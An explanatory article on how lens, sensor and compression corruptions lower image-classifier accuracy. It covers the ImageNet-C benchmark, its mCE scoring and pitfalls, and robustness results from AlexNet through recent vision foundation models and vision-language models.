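# Robustness of image classifiers to lens, sensor and compression corruptions

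## How a camera degrades a picture, and what robustness means

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a digital picture. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled photographs, and their developers usually report their accuracy on new photographs of the same kind. Pictures in real use are often worse, because the lens was badly focused, the sensor was small and the light poor, or a messaging app compressed the file to a fraction of its size. A classifier can then misidentify an object that any person would still recognise. Researchers who study corruption robustness measure how much accuracy a classifier loses in this way and look for ways to reduce the loss.

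For each picture, the network outputs one number per category it has learned. A final step, the softmax, scales these numbers to add up to one, and people often read them as the network's confidence in each label. Testers usually check only the top-ranked label ("top-1"). Some also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the five highest-ranked, because a photograph may show several objects but have a label for only one.

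### From the scene to the file

When a phone photographs a dog in a dim kitchen, light from the dog first passes through the lens. An ideal lens would focus the light from each point of the scene onto one point on the sensor. In a real lens, imperfections called aberrations, along with any focus error, spread that light into a small patch that overlaps its neighbours. The resulting blur removes fine detail first, such as the dog's whiskers and the texture of its fur. Geometric distortion is a separate fault that moves image points without necessarily blurring them. In barrel distortion, for example, the kitchen door frame bows outward near the edge of a wide-angle shot.

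Blur removes detail and distortion moves it, so they need separate tests. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, list blur and geometry as different effects, and *RobustCLEVR* (2023), a test set of computer-rendered scenes, applies lens distortion and defocus blur as separate steps. Becker and colleagues also discuss tests of object detectors, which are programs that draw a box around each object. If a test moves the image points but not the reference boxes, part of the measured loss comes from the outdated boxes. Classifier tests avoid this problem because the label applies to the whole picture and stays correct.

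The sensor sits behind the lens and is a grid of cells that turn light into electric charge. Photons arrive at random, so two cells under the same even light record slightly different amounts. This variation is called shot noise, and it depends on brightness. The electronics also add read noise, which is independent of brightness. Phones have more trouble with noise than large cameras do. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of a typical phone sensor as about 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 for a full-size one, and estimates that the phone's small aperture lets in roughly a hundredth of the light. The phone compensates by amplifying the signal (a higher ISO setting), which also amplifies the noise.

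A longer exposure would also help, but the dog moves, which blurs the picture. A camera with an adjustable aperture could open it wider, but then only a thin slice of the kitchen would be in focus. Photographers call this three-way trade-off the exposure triangle. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024) use it in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* to argue that pictures taken in poor light can show noise, motion blur and shallow focus all at once, a combination that is missing from tests that apply one fault at a time.

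The picture is now a RAW image, which has only one colour reading per pixel because each sensor cell sits under a red, green or blue filter. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor (ISP), converts it into a viewable picture. The chip subtracts the small signal that the cells give even in darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light. It then demosaics the image by estimating the two missing colours at each pixel from the pixels around it, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished photograph are estimated. White balance removes the tint of the kitchen lamp. Tone mapping fits the sensor's 10 to 14 bits of brightness into 8 to 10 and often raises the contrast. Denoising smooths the grain, but too much of it blurs the fur again, this time in software. Many phones also merge a burst of frames, which reduces noise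 but can leave ghost edges where the dog moved.

The harm each step does depends on the camera. In the baseline pipeline of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), denoising and demosaicing cause most of the distortion because the tone and colour steps are reversible by design. JPEG compression at quality 90 adds more loss. Commercial pipelines are harder to study. Delbracio and colleagues note that the order of the steps varies and that two makers can tune the same chip to produce different looks. *Towards Low Light Enhancement with RAW Images* (2021) treats the details as a black box because manufacturers keep them secret.

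Resizing and compression come last. Shrinking a picture permanently removes detail, and enlarging it, as in digital zoom, means estimating detail that the camera never recorded. JPEG, the usual file format, saves space by storing fine detail coarsely or not at all. Editing programs and social networks compress pictures again with their own settings, as *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020) points out, so a photograph from the web may have been compressed several times.

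### The "clean" photographs of ImageNet

Much of the research on this problem uses ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled pictures. In practice, people mean the 1,000-category subset used in an annual recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they collected its 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs (fifty per category) from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers to check the labels. The organisers reviewed 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five labelling errors. The categories can be narrow, and 120 of them are dog breeds.

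The literature calls these photographs "clean", but they are clean only by comparison, because they had already passed through a lens, a sensor and an ISP. *Optimizing JPEG Quantization for Classification Networks* (2020) gives their average size as 482 by 415 pixels and notes that they had also been shrunk and lossily compressed. *Picking Up Quantization Steps for Compressed Image Classification* (2023) tallied the compression settings in the training set and found that nearly 80% of the images matched JPEG quality 96. That compression is mild, but a test that adds noise or compression to an ImageNet photograph adds it to whatever was already there. One way around this is to start from larger files. *Optimizing JPEG Quantization for Classification Networks* took the large Flickr originals (1933 by 1592 pixels on average) of a later test set, ImageNetV2, and shrank them to ImageNet size,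 which removes the visible traces of compression.

### What robustness means

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images for which the classifier's top-ranked label is correct. A corruption is a change that lowers an image's quality without changing its correct label, and that does not depend on the classifier being tested. Its severity is its strength setting, usually from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong).

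Corruptions are one kind of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model learned from and those it gets in use. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) places them among the shifts that change only the images, not the mix of labels or what each label means. Experiments on corruptions are unusually well controlled, because every corrupted image has a clean version and the tester can attribute the difference in accuracy to the corruption.

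The survey takes its formal definition from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted test images. For a classifier *f* and a set of corruptions *C*, corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

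Here *x* is a photograph from the ordinary distribution 𝒟 and *y* is its correct label. The formula is easiest to read from the inside. Apply one corruption *c* to the photographs and find the share that *f* still labels correctly. Then average that share over all the corruptions in *C*, giving each a weight that approximates how often it turns up in the real world. (The summary score for ImageNet-C simply weights its fifteen types equally.)

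Hendrycks and Dietterich set this against adversarial robustness, the subject of most robustness research at the time, which they write as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The symbol δ stands for a pattern of changes to the pixel values, and the budget *b* keeps it small, often too small for a person to notice. An attacker looks for the δ that does the most damage to this particular network, in practice a new one for each picture. The second formula gives the worst case over these small, tailored changes. The first gives an average over changes that may be plain to see and that nobody designed against the network, such as those from a dirty lens. A good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other, although Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against adversarial noise, also made a network's answers steadier under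 ordinary small changes. Steadiness differs from both measures because it counts only how often the label stays the same, so a network that is consistently wrong can still get a perfect score.

An invented example shows what an average can hide. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and does as follows on four corruptions:

| Corruption | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 52% |
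| Shot noise | 61% |
| JPEG compression | 74% |
| Barrel distortion | 73% |
| Average | 65% |
| Minimum | 52% |

The minimum here is only the lowest accuracy on a list of corruptions chosen in advance, not a worst case in the adversarial sense. Suppose a second model scores 63% on all four corruptions. It has a lower average than the first model but a much higher minimum. If the camera works at night, and 60% of its pictures are noisy, 20% are blurred, 10% are affected by compression and 10% by distortion, the first model's expected accuracy drops to 61.7%, so the second model also has the higher expected accuracy.

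### The first experiments

Researchers in face and handwriting recognition assembled the first degraded test images, including a face collection with five kinds of distortion and a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with noise, motion blur and low contrast. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) then ran what they call the first large-scale evaluation of deep networks on natural images of varying quality. They took 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs, ten per category, and applied blur, noise, reduced contrast, and JPEG and JPEG2000 compression, one at a time and at a range of strengths. They then tested four networks of the day on the degraded images without retraining them.

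Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. It fell markedly even under moderate blur, and at the second-strongest noise setting the networks averaged below 20% on pictures that people could still recognise easily. A picture of a Persian cat was labelled a toy poodle under slight blur and a chow-chow under noise. Dodge and Karam also examined the responses inside one of the networks, VGG-16, as it processed that picture. Blur barely changed the responses of the first layer but greatly changed those of the last convolutional layer, whereas noise changed responses from the first layer onward. They tentatively suggested that blur lowers accuracy because the networks rely on textures, which blur removes.

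Dodge and Karam found that compression hardly affected the networks until JPEG quality fell below about 10 on a scale that goes up to 100. They treat quality 100 as the uncompressed original, but ImageNet pictures were already JPEGs. The networks had also learned from JPEGs, which may partly explain why further compression did so little harm.

Hendrycks and Dietterich review other studies that soon followed. Hosseini and colleagues made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail by using impulse noise, a scatter of wrong pixel values. In a further study in 2017, Dodge and Karam presented evidence that people recognize noisy and blurred pictures better than networks do, even after the networks have trained on those faults. Vasiljevic and colleagues trained networks further on blurred images and found that training on one type of blur did not prepare them well enough for other types.

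### What a tester has to decide

These groups each chose their own distortion types and strengths, so their results are hard to compare. A shared benchmark gives everyone the same set, but someone still had to choose that set, and anyone testing for a particular camera has to choose again.

Researchers who measure robustness must choose which effects to simulate. Testing separate faults such as blur, noise and low contrast is easy, but Drenkow and colleagues object that an engineer controls causes (exposure time, ISO, aperture) and that a single cause changes several effects together. They propose collecting varied pictures along with the camera settings, and estimating statistically how accuracy would change if the camera had taken every picture at, say, a higher ISO. The method needs a diagram of which setting influences which, as well as the settings themselves, which publishers of public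 data sets typically strip out. Drenkow and colleagues report that the method is robust to mistakes in the diagram.

A less obvious problem is that the same severity level can mean different amounts of damage for different corruptions. Becker and colleagues applied ImageNet-C-style corruptions to a set of everyday photographs and measured the change. One common measure, PSNR, compares images pixel by pixel, and lower values mean more damage. At severity 3, PSNR was 15.8 decibels for Gaussian noise and 26.7 for JPEG. Colour saturation was milder at severity 3 than at severity 1 on a learned measure of visible difference (0.083 against 0.112). The accuracy tests in that work are on object detectors, but these figures concern the images alone.

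Automatic image-quality scores seem to be an unreliable way to set corruption strength. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tested four existing scores that need no clean original and found that they barely predict which ImageNet-C images a network classifies correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the results for three networks ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the rank correlation between quality score and accuracy never exceeded 0.43. It is better to measure the actual camera or, if that isn't possible, to test every severity and report the accuracy at each.

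Tests also differ in where in the imaging chain they introduce the fault. Dodge and Karam added noise independently to each colour value of the finished picture. Real noise enters at the sensor and then passes through the ISP and the compressor. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) traces noise through the processing of a Canon EOS 30D and shows that each colour channel has its own noise curve after demosaicing, and that JPEG compression reduces the noise. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) object that the usual benchmarks alter pictures that are already digital, and they use a real camera instead. Simulating the fault on RAW data is a compromise between these approaches, but it requires guessing what the ISP does next.

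The last decision is how to score the models. Besides choosing between top-1 and top-5 accuracy, and between the average and the minimum, the tester can report either the accuracy that remains or the accuracy lost, and these can rank models differently. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 65% and another falls from 70% to 62%. The first loses more accuracy but is still right more often.

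## The standard test: building, scoring and reading ImageNet-C

Most researchers use ImageNet-C instead of making these choices themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying fifteen corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This produced 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. A tester downloads them, runs an already trained classifier on them and counts the errors.

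### The fifteen corruptions

| Group | Corruptions in the test | Spare corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the object, and elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation wherever they could, so the fog, for example, differs from photograph to photograph.

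About half the corruptions on the list imitate effects that arise in a camera. Gaussian and shot noise represent a sensor in poor light, defocus blur a badly focused lens, and motion blur a moving camera. Pixelation and JPEG represent later processing, when software resizes and compresses the image. Brightness and contrast overlap partly with exposure and tone mapping. Snow, fog and frosted glass come between the camera and the object.

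ImageNet-C omits many camera effects, including coma, astigmatism, barrel distortion, dark corners and wrong white balance. Its elastic transformation is a poor substitute for barrel distortion because it warps small patches of the picture, whereas a lens displaces the whole frame smoothly. The benchmark adds noise to the finished photograph, so demosaicing and denoising never act on it. JPEG is the only compression format, and each picture has only one corruption. Later test sets fill some of these gaps. According to the overview by Wang and colleagues, ImageNet-3DCC uses scene depth to simulate near and far focus and adds low-light noise and video compression, while CCC combines corruptions in pairs.

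The benchmark's main rule is that developers should not train a network on the fifteen test corruptions. They may train it on any pictures, and may crop, mirror or distort those pictures in other ways, including by adding uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how networks handle corruptions they have not seen before, since people do this easily. Developers who break the rule should say so. They can use the four spare corruptions to choose between training settings, and run the main test only at the end. Some of the spare corruptions resemble those in the test, though. Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur, and speckle noise, like shot noise, gets stronger in brighter areas.

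The rule against training on the test corruptions is easy to break by accident. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures that has its own corrupted edition. They used AutoAugment, a popular recipe of automatic image changes, and learned afterwards that it included brightness and contrast changes, so they had in effect trained on two of the test corruptions. They warned readers not to compare those results directly with other people's.

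### From error rates to one number

Write $E_f(c,s)$ for the share of pictures that classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*, counting only its top-ranked label. The corruption error (CE) adds up these error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest:

$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c)=\frac{\sum_{s}E_f(c,s)}{\sum_{s}E_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,s)}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE}_f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_f(c)$$

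The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen values. Researchers multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of the pictures wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any reference classifier would do. Using a hypothetical one that is always wrong would make mCE a plain average error rate.

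ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, has an mCE of 76.7. Here are its results on the five corruptions closest to lens, sensor and compression corruptions. Its error rates are calculated by multiplying its CE by AlexNet's error.

| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (calculated) | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% | 104 |
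| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 | 73% | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 77% | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 | 62% | 97 |
| JPEG | 60.7% | 77 | 47% | 132 |

The five CE values average 79.4, slightly worse than the overall 76.7. ResNet-50's lead over AlexNet is therefore a little smaller on these faults than on the whole test, where good results on brightness (57) and fog (66) lower the average. CE doesn't show which corruption does more harm, because it measures a network's errors relative to AlexNet's. Defocus blur and JPEG have almost the same CE, yet ResNet-50 gets 62% of the blurred pictures wrong and only 47% of the compressed ones. Comparing harm requires converting CE back to error rates. Doing this for all fifteen corruptions gives ResNet-50 an average accuracy of about 39%, compared with 76.1% on clean photographs.

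Because mCE divides by AlexNet's error, an extra percentage point of error on brightness raises it by about 0.12, but an extra point on impulse noise raises it by only 0.07. The score can also exceed 100: with the 2019 AlexNet values, a network that is always wrong would score about 129. A network whose accuracy doesn't drop under corruption would score about 1.29 times its clean error, or about 31 for ResNet-50. A low mCE can therefore come from good clean accuracy, a small drop under corruption, or both.

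Relative mCE is meant to isolate the loss. It subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_f(c)=\frac{\sum_{s}\big[E_f(c,s)-E_f(\text{clean})\big]}{\sum_{s}\big[E_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,s)-E_{\text{AlexNet}}(\text{clean})\big]}$$

JPEG compression, for example, raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 60.7%, a rise of 17 points, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 47%, a rise of 23. ResNet-50 has a CE of 77 because it still makes fewer errors than AlexNet on compressed pictures, but its relative CE is 132 because its error rose more. Averaged over the whole test, AlexNet's error rises by about 35 points and ResNet-50's by about 37, so relative mCE worsens from 100 for AlexNet to 105.0 for ResNet-50, even though mCE improves from 100 to 76.7.

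Relative mCE has its own bias, because a more accurate network can lose more accuracy. If noise is so heavy that every network is reduced to guessing, AlexNet loses 56 percentage points and ResNet-50 loses 76, which gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of about 135 even though the two perform equally on the noisy pictures. Corruptions that barely raised AlexNet's error also weigh heavily, because their denominators are small. For example, SqueezeNet, a very compact network, has a relative CE of 229 on JPEG. Publishing the clean error and the fifteen separate error rates is safest, because readers can calculate either summary from them.

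### From AlexNet to ResNeXt

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the well-known networks of the time, all trained on clean ImageNet pictures only.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
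| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

mCE fell steadily from AlexNet to ResNet, but relative mCE did not. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains came mostly from better accuracy and that robustness itself had barely changed. DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine more features than a ResNet does, were exceptions. DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later layers, and ResNeXt runs parallel paths within a layer. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but has a lower mCE. Larger versions did better still, while a CondenseNet designed to be small enough for phones had an mCE of 80.8 and an even smaller version had 84.6.

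These results date from 2019, and some of them have not held up. Wang and colleagues ran many networks through a single test program and found an mCE of 68.0 for a newer ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 80.1%. That is almost nine points lower, and so better, than the 2019 ResNet-50. Their ResNeXt-50 scored 69.8, slightly worse than their ResNet-50, even though ResNeXt is the newer design. Their DenseNet-161 has the same clean accuracy as the one in the table (77.1%), but its mCE is 69.1, compared with the 66.4 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported. Differences in the stored weights or in the test program could explain this gap. The name of an architecture is not enough to identify a score, and a claim of improvement needs a baseline that the same people ran in the same way.

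Among the networks in that comparison trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, MViTv2-L did best, with an mCE of 41.9. It is a transformer, a network that typically cuts the picture into patches and learns how they relate. Size doesn't fully account for the transformers' lead. MaxViT-B, also a transformer, scored 46.5 with 119 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while ResNeXt-101, which is not a transformer, scored 52.9 with 127 million.

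A network with a good mCE can still have unreliable confidence. Wang and colleagues also measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. VOLO-D5, another transformer, had an mCE of 42.9 but a calibration error on ImageNet-C more than twice AlexNet's. A system that refers uncertain pictures to a person needs to be tested for calibration error as well as mCE.

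### Recent models, and what size and data explain

The best (lowest) ImageNet-C scores now come from very large general-purpose image networks. *DINOv3* (2025) compares a seven-billion-parameter network, trained on unlabeled images, with other large networks. The comparison uses a linear probe, in which the network stays frozen and only a single new layer on top of it learns the ImageNet categories. The images are 448 or 512 pixels wide.

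| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (7 billion parameters) | 88.4% | 81.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 (largest version) | 87.3% | 79.5% | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 80.2% | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 79.5% | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO (7 billion) | 85.9% | 77.1% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP (18 billion) | 87.9% | 79.3% | 33.0 |
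| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 40.0 |

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of these models' ImageNet-C ranking. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs but has a much worse ImageNet-C score. If the scores are mCE values calculated with the 2019 AlexNet errors, a network with DINOv3's clean error and no drop in accuracy under corruption would score about 15, so DINOv3's 19.6 leaves little room for improvement on this test.

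Size explains only part of the progress. Wang and colleagues found that mCE falls roughly in a straight line as networks grow to about 100 million parameters, and that further growth brings little. The ConvNeXt family fits this pattern, since going from 89 to 198 million parameters moved mCE only from 47.1 to about 47.0. The ViT family in the same survey doesn't fit it. With the same pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the larger ImageNet collection, ViT-B scored 61.8 and the larger ViT-L scored 39.7. DINOv2 also improves with size. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) gives scores of 54.3, 42.8 and 31.4 for its small, base and large versions. On the other hand, Web-DINO scores 31.2 though it is as large as DINOv3, and EVA-CLIP scores 33.0 though it is more than twice that size.

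More pretraining data also does not guarantee a better mCE. In the survey, a ViT-L pretrained on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned web images, had higher clean accuracy than the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k (86.3% against 84.4%) but a clearly worse mCE (48.3 against 39.7). Similarly, in *DINOv2* (2023), OpenCLIP, a very large network also pretrained on LAION-2B, had a worse mCE (45.3) than iBOT, a smaller network pretrained on ImageNet-22k (43.9).

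*Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* tests the role of data more directly. It describes networks trained to imitate DINOv2 using only the 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures. They scored 50.5, 38.6 and 29.9, slightly better than the DINOv2 versions of the same size, which had used 142 million pictures. A network can evidently acquire this robustness without training on the large data set itself, but it still needs a teacher that was trained on it.

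Size and data both help, but the training recipe matters at least as much in several of these pairs. Such tables can't precisely separate these effects, because the networks differ in several ways at once.

The large collections of web pictures used to train these models may well include copies of the test pictures, since the validation photographs came from Flickr and other public sources and have been available for more than a decade. The collections certainly include many compressed, blurred and noisy photographs, which makes it less likely that the test faults are new to the network.

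ImageNetV2 offers an indirect check for memorisation because its pictures were collected later, so a network that had memorised the validation set should do unusually badly on it. DINOv3 loses 7.0 points between the validation set and ImageNetV2, the smallest drop in the table, while PEcore loses 7.7 and Franca 9.5. This is some evidence against the idea that memorisation explains DINOv3's lead, but it isn't proof, since the ImageNetV2 pictures also came from Flickr and may be in the same collections. A developer can settle the question by searching the training data for near-copies of the test pictures and publishing the result.

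### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven of these models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It applied 42 corruptions at three strengths each, plus seven simple changes such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests visual perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which needs more specialist knowledge and reasoning. The main results cover nine models that answered without first writing out their reasoning.

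At its strongest setting on MMBench, JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points on average and the InternVL models' by 0.6. Strong shot noise lowered scores more, by about 5 points for Qwen and up to 13 for Gemma. By far the largest losses came from a resampling operation called "upsample" (26 to 34 points at its strongest) and from elastic transformation (23 to 29 points). Mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6.

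Saxena and colleagues describe the models as semantically strong but spatially fragile. They suggest the fragility arises because these networks cut pictures into patches, and distortion and resampling disturb the contents of each patch. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis. A vertical flip lowered scores by 10.3 points and a horizontal flip by 6.9, but these results need care because a flip can change the right answer to a question about left and right. When it does, the flip isn't a corruption in the sense used here, because the correct label has changed.

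Losses on MMMU-Pro were much smaller, but that doesn't show that the models were robust. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures entirely, accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so the models could answer many MMMU-Pro questions from the text alone. On average, Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on MMMU-Pro with corrupted pictures than with clean ones. Tests of vision-language models should include a run without pictures, because otherwise a model that ignores them will look robust.

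The benchmark has its own mCE, which uses 49 changes instead of fifteen corruptions and, on MMBench, Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet as the reference. Qwen3-VL-30B's score of 62.9 is therefore not comparable to the 62.2 that ResNeXt-101 scored in 2019. Larger models again do not always do better. The three Qwen models improve with size (77.5, 70.8 and 62.9), but the InternVL models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters score 98.3, 81.2 and 92.0.

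### Saving, resizing and other differences in procedure

A tester can follow the formulas correctly and still get a score that can't be compared with anyone else's. One common reason is that Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a downloaded picture with Gaussian noise also has some compression. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the downloaded files with the same corruptions applied in the computer's memory and finds the downloaded files significantly harder to classify. The apparent cause is JPEG artefacts, which are barely visible but lower accuracy on several of the corruptions.

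This matters most when a tester mixes the two methods. The published AlexNet errors were measured on the saved files, so a tester who applies the corruptions in memory and then divides by those errors will get a misleadingly low CE. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) avoids the problem by treating the two as separate tests, with eighteen corruptions each in an in-memory and a saved version.

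Resizing is another source of error. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the noise. If each new pixel is the average of four old ones with independent noise, the noise falls by half. Shrinking also makes a blur span fewer pixels. For this reason, *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), which studies networks with 64-pixel input, uses the ready-made Tiny ImageNet-C instead of shrunken ImageNet-C pictures. However, an early version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warns that scores on corrupted 32-pixel pictures do not predict robustness on larger ones.

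Enlarging the images also changes the test. The standard ImageNet-C files are already 224 pixels square, but many programs prepare ordinary ImageNet photographs by scaling the shorter side to 256 pixels and cutting out the central 224. Applied to an ImageNet-C file, those steps smooth the noise slightly and remove almost a quarter of the picture. For a network with 512-pixel input, the tester can either enlarge the standard files, which spreads each grain of noise over several pixels, or apply the corruptions again at the larger size, where a blur of the same width in pixels covers a smaller part of the object. Both methods are reasonable, but they test different things, so testers should report which one they used.

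The AlexNet reference values also vary. Fischer and Alemi note that papers use slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C, and they took their own AlexNet values from an earlier paper by Yin and colleagues. ResNet-50's error on JPEG is about 46.7%, which gives a CE of 77 with AlexNet's published error of 60.7%. If another laboratory measured AlexNet's error at 58%, the same ResNet-50 would have a CE of about 81. Fischer and Alemi also give the plain average error, which doesn't depend on AlexNet's values. Wang and colleagues complain that many papers on new methods give only one of the two measures, so readers can't compare the methods.

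### Unequal severities

The mismatch that Becker and colleagues measured at severity 3 extends over the whole scale. Gaussian noise at severity 1 changes pixel values more than JPEG compression at severity 5, with a PSNR of 22.3 decibels against 24.4. The ranking reverses on LPIPS, their learned measure, where higher means worse. JPEG at severity 5 scores 0.416, against 0.329 for noise at severity 1, and is about level with noise at severity 2.

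Some corruptions don't get steadily stronger as severity increases. Elastic transformation has a PSNR of 12.8 decibels at severity 2 and 18.7 at severity 3, so the picture changes less at the higher setting. Frosted-glass blur is slightly milder by PSNR at severity 4 than at severity 3. Saxena and colleagues, who set their own strengths, found that the Qwen models lost 7.0 points under this blur at the low setting and only 4.1 at the high one. Accuracy can therefore rise at some severity steps without any fault in the classifier.

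Rescaling every corruption to the same PSNR wouldn't make them equally hard. At severity 5, brightness has a lower PSNR than Gaussian noise (9.4 decibels against 10.6) because it shifts almost every pixel. Yet brightness is the easiest corruption for AlexNet, with an average error of 56.5%, and Gaussian noise is one of the hardest. Becker and colleagues say their measurements describe the pictures and don't measure difficulty. They used photographs from outside ImageNet, so the exact values may differ for ImageNet-C.

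A corruption is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, which is harder to ensure at the top of the severity scale. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for adjusting a network's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5 on the grounds that the damage often hides the object. In its measurements on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, Gaussian noise visibly lowers accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. If a person can't name the object either, we learn little about the network from its error. Since mCE gives severity 5 the same weight as severity 1, it is worth reporting each level separately and having people label a sample of the most heavily corrupted pictures.

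### Sampling error

Even a perfectly run test uses a limited number of pictures. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for the full 50,000 validation photographs and 1.6 points for a sample of 1,000. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on each side, so for 1,000 photographs it runs from roughly 47% to 53%. Running those 1,000 photographs through all 75 settings doesn't make the sample 75 times larger, because the same objects appear each time.

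The vision-language results above are in this range. With 869 questions and an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is about 1.1 points. Strong JPEG compression lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, or about three questions per model. It is fair to say that compression did little harm, but a difference this small is too small to rank two models by.

A comparison of two models is more precise when both are tested on the same pictures, because the same pictures tend to be difficult for both and much of the random variation cancels out. If two models have nearly equal accuracy on 1,000 pictures, and exactly one of them is right on 100 of those pictures, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.0 percentage point. It would be about 2.2 points if each model were tested on a separate sample. Testers should therefore keep each model's answer to every picture, not only the totals.

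Results for a single category are much less certain, because the full validation set has only fifty photographs per category. At 50% accuracy, that gives a standard error of seven percentage points. Someone who needs a classifier for a handful of objects will have to collect more pictures of them.

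## Testing against lens blur and geometric distortion

ImageNet-C simulates an out-of-focus lens by spreading every point of light into a disk that is equally bright throughout and identical in red, green and blue. Geometry predicts this shape for an otherwise perfect lens focused at the wrong distance. A real lens often produces a lopsided, uneven patch with coloured fringes, and the patch changes from the centre of the picture to the edge.

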